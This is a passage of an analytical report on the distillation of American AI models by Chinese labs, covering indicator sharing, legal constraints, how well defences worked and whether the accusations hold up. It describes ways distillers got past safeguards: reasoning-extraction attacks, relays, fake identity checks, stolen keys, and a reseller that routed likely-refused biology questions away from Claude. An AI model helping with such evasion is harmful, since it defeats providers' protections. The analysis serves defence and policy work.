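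The advisory also lists which American models each lab targeted, though it dates some of the activity to before those models came out. A provider could use the list to decide which of its models to watch most closely. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* suggests another purpose, noting that governments tend to publish this kind of detail shortly before they discuss sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying they had no factual or legal basis.

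### Privacy and competition law

Many useful indicators are personal data. European law can treat an IP address as personal data, although it recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process such data as far as is strictly necessary. American law may limit when a provider can disclose the contents of its customers' communications. When a reseller uses a stolen card or a hijacked account, the card or account details shared as indicators belong to the victim.

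Prompts are the most sensitive item to share. Moonshot's relay sent Claude the confidential data of people who thought they were using Kimi. If Anthropic had given OpenAI a sample of those prompts as evidence, it would have exposed their data to another company. Anthropic could instead share a prompt template after staff had checked that it contained nothing from a real user. That doesn't work for a relay, whose requests may have no template in common.

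Sharing indicators also raises a problem under competition law. A company can generally choose its own customers, but an agreement among competitors to refuse someone may be an illegal boycott. A small AI developer that lost access to Claude, GPT and Gemini in the same week might well suspect a boycott, especially as all three providers forbid customers from using their outputs to build competing models.

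In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such sharing from antitrust law and protected companies from some lawsuits. In return, companies must remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to a threat. The 2015 act is probably the expiring law that Geller mentions.

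The Act may not cover every kind of distillation, because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. A reseller that uses stolen keys is clearly doing more than that, but a lab whose employees buy subscriptions in their own names and share them with colleagues may not be.

Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by sharing facts and leaving each recipient to decide what to do. Reporting that 40 cards paid for accounts that sent the same template is easier to defend than asking other companies to ban those customers. Companies should also keep prices and business plans out of the exchange. The Frontier Model Forum says its system protects members' intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, but it hasn't published the rules members follow.

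### When a mistake spreads

If one provider bans a customer by mistake, the customer can usually use another while appealing. If providers copy each other's bans, the customer may lose access to every major model at once, and the provider that made the original mistake may never learn of the other bans.

Suppose Northgate shares the payment fingerprints of 1,000 banned customers, 50 of whom are honest, and Eastbrook has all 1,000 as customers too. If Eastbrook banned everyone on the list, it would ban 950 distillers and 50 honest customers. Now suppose it bans only the accounts that its own detector also flags, and that the detector catches 80 per cent of distillers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest customers. If the two companies' mistakes were independent, Eastbrook would ban 760 distillers and almost certainly no honest customers.

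But a research group that tests both companies' models with the same questions could set off both detectors. Eastbrook might then tell Northgate that it had confirmed the match, and Northgate would believe it had two independent pieces of evidence when both came from one harmless test.

To prevent this, each indicator needs a record of who first reported it and why. The sender also needs a way to withdraw it, which STIX allows by marking a record as revoked. Neither helps if recipients don't reverse the bans they have already made. A provider could therefore keep a list of the accounts it banned because of each indicator, and review them if the sender withdraws that indicator.

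### Matching records at clouds and routers

Cloud platforms and routers can help find distillers without handing over their customers' identities. Anthropic could send Amazon a list of indicators, and Amazon could compare it with its Bedrock records, investigate the matches and act under its own terms. Amazon might tell Anthropic only how many accounts it had closed. This would fit more easily with Amazon's promise not to share customers' inputs and outputs, though Anthropic would have to trust Amazon to investigate properly.

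A router could do the same with something like an email feedback loop. When a request looks suspicious, the provider would send the request's reference number to the router, which would look up the customer and check their other requests. The router would see all 90,000 daily requests from a customer who spread them evenly over three providers, while each provider would see only 30,000.

Providers could make this a condition of supplying a router, since they benefit from knowing that someone is investigating. The router might still hesitate to close a high-spending customer's account. The provider could check whether similar requests continued, and limit all the router's traffic if they did. That would also slow the router's honest customers, but it would give the router a strong reason to act on the next report.

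Sharing indicators is harder when a distiller buys transcripts of other people's conversations with a model, because there may be no distillation account to report. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying third-party conversations as more elusive than direct attacks. The most useful indicator would be the identity of the application or router that sold the transcripts, because every provider that supplies the seller with model access could then investigate it or cut it off.

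## How well the defences have worked

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that distillers now get far less of their models' reasoning. The figures come from the companies' own records and tests and measure different things.

| Result | What the company counted | Period | Effect of an undetected campaign on the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested Claude reasoning fell by 90 to 99% | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted | October 2026 against an unspecified earlier period | Probably makes the fall look too large |
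| Tens of thousands of Claude accounts banned | Accounts linked to distillation | Not given | None |
| OpenAI stopped a campaign by 28 July | Users and prompts that fitted one extraction pattern | 1 to 28 July 2026 | None |
| OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week | Accounts in coordinated networks | 2026, with more in the summer | None |
| Attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra succeed less than 1% of the time | Simulated attacks | Tests published in November 2026 | None |

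"None" is not reassuring here. It means that the figure would look the same however much the undetected campaign collected.

### The fall in harvested Claude reasoning

On 12 October, Anthropic announced what it called early evidence that distillers were harvesting less data, but the sentence quoted in Deccan Chronicle refers only to reasoning tokens. A distiller could lose 99 per cent of the reasoning and still collect every final answer, so useful training data may have fallen by much less.

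The range is also wide. A distiller using the same methods would need ten times as many attempts to collect the same amount of reasoning after a 90 per cent fall, and 100 times as many after 99 per cent. 许 gives no dates for the comparison. Anthropic began charging for blocked requests on 24 September, so its full set of defences had been running for less than three weeks when it announced the result, and some labs may not have had time to adapt.

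Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. In each row of this invented example, recognised extraction falls from 100 units to five, so Anthropic would report a 95 per cent fall.

| What happens | Missed before | Missed after | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic recognises everything | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Some distillers switch to a technique it misses | 0 | 20 | 75% |
| It misses one campaign throughout | 50 | 50 | 63% |
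| It misses that campaign, but its defences still hinder it | 50 | 10 | 90% |

The last row is realistic because preserved thinking restricts every account it covers, whether or not Anthropic suspects the customer. The second row is also realistic because at least one lab has systematically searched for ways to get past the safeguards.

### Bans and shutdowns

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how much data distillers obtained. Anthropic banned some accounts within two hours of their first attack, but the average time to a ban isn't given. Suppose Anthropic banned half of a pool after two hours and the other half after 30 days, with every account sending requests at the same rate. The half banned after two hours would have supplied only 0.3 per cent of the distiller's data.

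新智元 reports that OpenAI wants distillers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost. The number of accounts OpenAI bans each week doesn't measure any of these. If that number stays high for months, resellers are probably replacing accounts about as fast as OpenAI closes them, although OpenAI could also be working through a backlog of old accounts.

Johnson reports that the first activity OpenAI saw from the July campaign was at a low level on 1 July. Between 25 and 28 July, OpenAI's count of suspicious users rose from 4,000 to 15,000. Either the campaign nearly quadrupled in three days or OpenAI was still finding accounts that were already part of it. The operators were therefore active for about four weeks, and possibly longer if OpenAI missed earlier activity. The published figures don't show how many of their prompts succeeded.

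OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring. But according to 新智元, the flaw that let reasoning move between conversations wasn't fixed until September. For at least a month after the bans, a distiller with new accounts might still have been able to use the same technique.

Simulated attacks avoid one of these problems, because OpenAI knows about every attack it launches. It used six AI models as attackers. Their success rate at extracting the reasoning behind the current answer fell from 22.9 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.9 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from earlier in a conversation, the rate fell from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent. The tests don't measure how well the defences would work against a lab using a technique that the six attackers never tried.

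### Where distillers went next

When Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two main pools, the traffic soon moved to the second. Anthropic's totals suggest that a lab can collect many millions of exchanges around the time it is discovered. In its June letter, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, Uren reports. In September, it attributed more than 151 million between May and July. Even if the later total includes all 28.8 million, at least 122 million exchanges either came after 5 June or had not yet been linked to Alibaba when Anthropic wrote the letter.

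When Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu's data collection, Zhipu switched to another American company's model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic's figures for Fable would have improved while Zhipu continued to collect the same kind of data from the other company.

Similarly, the developer of the reseller platform for life scientists described earlier sent biology questions to more permissive models if Claude would probably refuse them, and wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. According to 许, Anthropic urges other developers to build defences, arguing that distillers can move to a less protected model.

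MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. It was responding to the model's launch, so the move isn't evidence that a defence displaced anyone. But a lab that can switch to a new model in a day can probably switch to an older, less protected one just as quickly.

Identity checks have also led to workarounds. Uren, drawing on Qian's research, describes intermediaries who make fake IDs. If these fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the checks in person.

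The defences still reduce what a distiller gets for its money if they force it to pay an agent's travel costs or use a weaker teacher model. The loss is small, however, if another company's model is nearly as good and much easier to access.

### Why the September totals were so high

In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges by three labs. The totals in its September report add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times as many. More distillation, weak defences and better detection could each have raised the figure.

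Alibaba accounts for about four fifths of the September total and doesn't appear in the February disclosure at all. Without Alibaba, the increase is from 16 million to about 39 million. How much of the growth is real therefore depends largely on whether Alibaba was already distilling Claude before February, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say it was, in late 2025. If they are right, Anthropic either missed that activity or chose not to disclose it, and part of the apparent growth comes from better detection or fuller disclosure. The agencies also accuse StepFun of distilling Claude in late 2025 and early 2026, but Anthropic doesn't name StepFun in either of its reports.

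There are also signs of real growth. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February and 12.1 million over 14 days in July. By then DeepSeek was relaying some of its own customers' requests to Claude, which gave it a large new supply of questions. The count for Moonshot, which was also relaying customers' requests, rose from 3.4 million to 23 million. The February disclosure doesn't give the period its totals cover, so we can't calculate how much the labs' daily rates rose.

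Anthropic's defences didn't keep the volume of exchanges down. By February it had classifiers for distillation, tools for finding coordinated accounts and stricter checks on the account types that fraudsters favoured, but Alibaba still reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

But the campaigns with published totals ended by July, before Anthropic introduced preserved thinking or started charging for blocked requests. The September totals are therefore consistent with the large fall that Anthropic reported in October. If the later defences cut useful exchanges by 90 per cent, a total of 190 million would fall to 19 million, still more than the February figure. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.9 million.

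Anthropic could separate growth from better detection by running its current detectors on logs from before February, if it still has those logs. Counting autumn exchanges with the same detectors, over a period as long as the one covered by the summer count, would better test the newer defences.

### How solid the accusations are

Outsiders can check very little of the evidence linking these campaigns to particular labs. OpenAI says that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but that it isn't clear whether all of the activity was related. The 15,000 suspicious users may therefore not all have been Moonshot's. OpenAI published no evidence for the attribution and declined to tell Johnson more "for security reasons".

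Anthropic gives more detail, some of which seems to come from what the labs asked Claude to do. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. Such requests could easily contain the names of internal projects and models, which may also explain how Anthropic can say that Claude's reasoning traces went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Those names would be much stronger evidence than a shared network address. However, Anthropic hasn't released the requests, and doing so could expose private data.

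Moonshot's customers could help test the claim that it relayed their prompts to Claude. A customer who kept a copy of a prompt could compare it with Anthropic's records. A match would show that the text had reached Claude, but it would take more evidence to rule out another company's involvement along the way.

The American agencies name six labs, five of which also appear in Anthropic's reports. This is only partly independent support for those reports, because Anthropic shared intelligence with the authorities and the agencies might be repeating the same evidence.

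China's Ministry of Commerce issued a general denial that doesn't address the particular accounts or relays Anthropic describes. Johnson had asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation by the time the article appeared.

#### The joint advisory's dates

The September advisory says that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of the 12 came out after DeepSeek had first released both V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025).

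| Models on the list | Release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Just about |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | Doubtful |
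| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI product name. They may refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

The agencies may have used "R1 and V3" to include later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released further models in the V3 series later that year. That would explain how Claude 3.7 could have been a teacher, but not how DeepSeek could have used Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, so either the end date or the list must be wrong.

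The list also leaves out the most obvious suspect, OpenAI's o1 family. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its reasoning traces around the time of R1's release, and the reasoning models OpenAI had released by then were all o1 models.

A different problem with the Moonshot entry is that it includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Anyone can run that model on their own computer, so training on its answers doesn't require a fake account and may not break any rule.

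These mistakes don't clear DeepSeek or Moonshot, because Anthropic's account of the July 2026 relays doesn't depend on the advisory, and an agency can compile a list carelessly from good evidence. But they make the advisory a poor source on which American model helped to train which Chinese one. The advisory also claims that V3's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The mistakes weaken that claim, since most of the listed models didn't exist when DeepSeek first released V3.

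### How much distillation contributes to Chinese models

Stopping distillation matters more if Chinese labs depend on it. The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the labs' development. Lambert doubted in February that it was even a crucial factor in their post-training, the stage that turns a general language model into a useful assistant. He also thought its effect on the gap between American and Chinese models would be hard to measure.

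He made several arguments:

- The benefits are uneven. A lab with no training data for a particular skill can improve quickly by distilling it, but gains much less where it already has a good method.
- Many different models can do the routine data processing that makes up much of distillation.
- The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, which a teacher's outputs can't replace. Lambert considers the Chinese labs' systems for this excellent.
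- A student can overtake its teacher. Lambert believes that Anthropic distilled an earlier Claude Sonnet from the larger Opus, and that Sonnet was for a time the better product.

Lambert was writing about 16 million exchanges. If his assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange also held for Alibaba's summer campaign, its 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times the size of the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. His doubts about volume don't apply to a campaign this large, but his points about reinforcement learning and the difficulty of using another model's outputs still do.

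OpenAI's own experiment gives Lambert some support, because the advantage of exact reasoning traces didn't hold at every level of computing power. According to 新智元, after the round of reinforcement learning, students trained on summaries did slightly better than those trained on exact traces when both had little computing power for answering. Hiding the exact traces may therefore matter most for hard problems that a model works on for a long time, and much less for quick answers.

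Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, argues that the effect of distillation can build up over time because, if AI systems do more and more AI research, a lab that copies today's abilities also has a better starting point for developing the next model. This seems right, but distillation is only one way to get that benefit. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary research assistant, and hiding Claude's reasoning would do little to prevent that.

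Lambert sees distillation partly as a substitute for scarce chips, because a lab can access a banned API more easily than it can smuggle in tens of thousands of processors. He concludes that restricting chip sales would do far more than trying to block distillation. Anthropic, however, argues that labs need advanced chips to distil on a large scale, and that the labs' rapid progress has made export controls look less effective than they are. Neither is neutral, since Anthropic has long supported export controls and Lambert builds open models with synthetic data.

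In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. The labs could best answer this by training the same model with and without the distilled data, but they have little reason to publish the result.

The next best test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind after providers cut off most of the reasoning. The result will take time to show, because a model released in December 2026 may have learned from reasoning harvested in July. Its developer may also have switched to a less protected teacher model since then. If Chinese labs kept pace through 2027 despite a sustained fall in harvesting across all the main providers, it would be hard to defend the agencies' description of distillation as the labs' critical core.

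### What the defences cost honest customers

Preserved thinking forced some developers to change software that edited earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic acknowledges this and says a small share of requests were wrongly blocked, but it doesn't say how many developers had to make changes or how long the changes took.

Customers now also pay for some of the requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake. Suppose a company sends a million requests a month and Anthropic wrongly blocks one in 1,000. At the prices used earlier, the charges would be about $2.50 a month if the requests were short questions and $500 if they were long coding sessions. For most companies, the interrupted work would probably cost more than the charges.

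Anthropic also loses the revenue from the distillers it turns away. According to 许, the company says that providers often have an incentive to do nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers pay their bills. This makes it more likely that blocked distillers will move to another provider, since one that is short of money may be reluctant to look closely at a large new customer who has just left a competitor.

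Broader restrictions would work better but harm far more people. In 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted them. Uren thinks the controls would probably have prevented Chinese labs from distilling those models, but only because they kept almost everyone else out too.

#### A company that says it was wrongly accused

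On 24 November, an anonymous user of the technology forum Hacker News asked how a company could prove that it wasn't distilling Claude (Cornelißen, 2026, *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*). The user said that Anthropic had accused their company of collecting Claude's answers to train a model and had given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. According to the user, the company doesn't train models, but it runs automated test questions whenever it changes its AI settings. The user suspected that these tests had triggered the accusation.

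Nobody has confirmed the story. The user did not publish Anthropic's message or reply to questions in the discussion, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. A company that was distilling Claude could have posted the same thing.

Still, the explanation is plausible, because automated tests, like distillers, send many similar questions and save the answers. In simulations, Khilar's detector made the same mistake with ordinary accounts that were testing a model. In another unconfirmed report from the same discussion, a user said that Anthropic's system had flagged an AI agent for "reasoning extraction" while the agent was working on tax forms.

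Several people suggested that someone had stolen the company's API key. If so, Anthropic could be right about the requests but wrong about who sent them. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for all activity on their accounts, so a company whose key was stolen would have to explain traffic it had never seen.

A company can't easily prove within a day that it has no hidden training project, but it can show what its test program does and how often it runs, though only if it has kept the records. Cornelißen recommends separate keys for testing and the live product, so that a company can see which one the suspicious requests came from.
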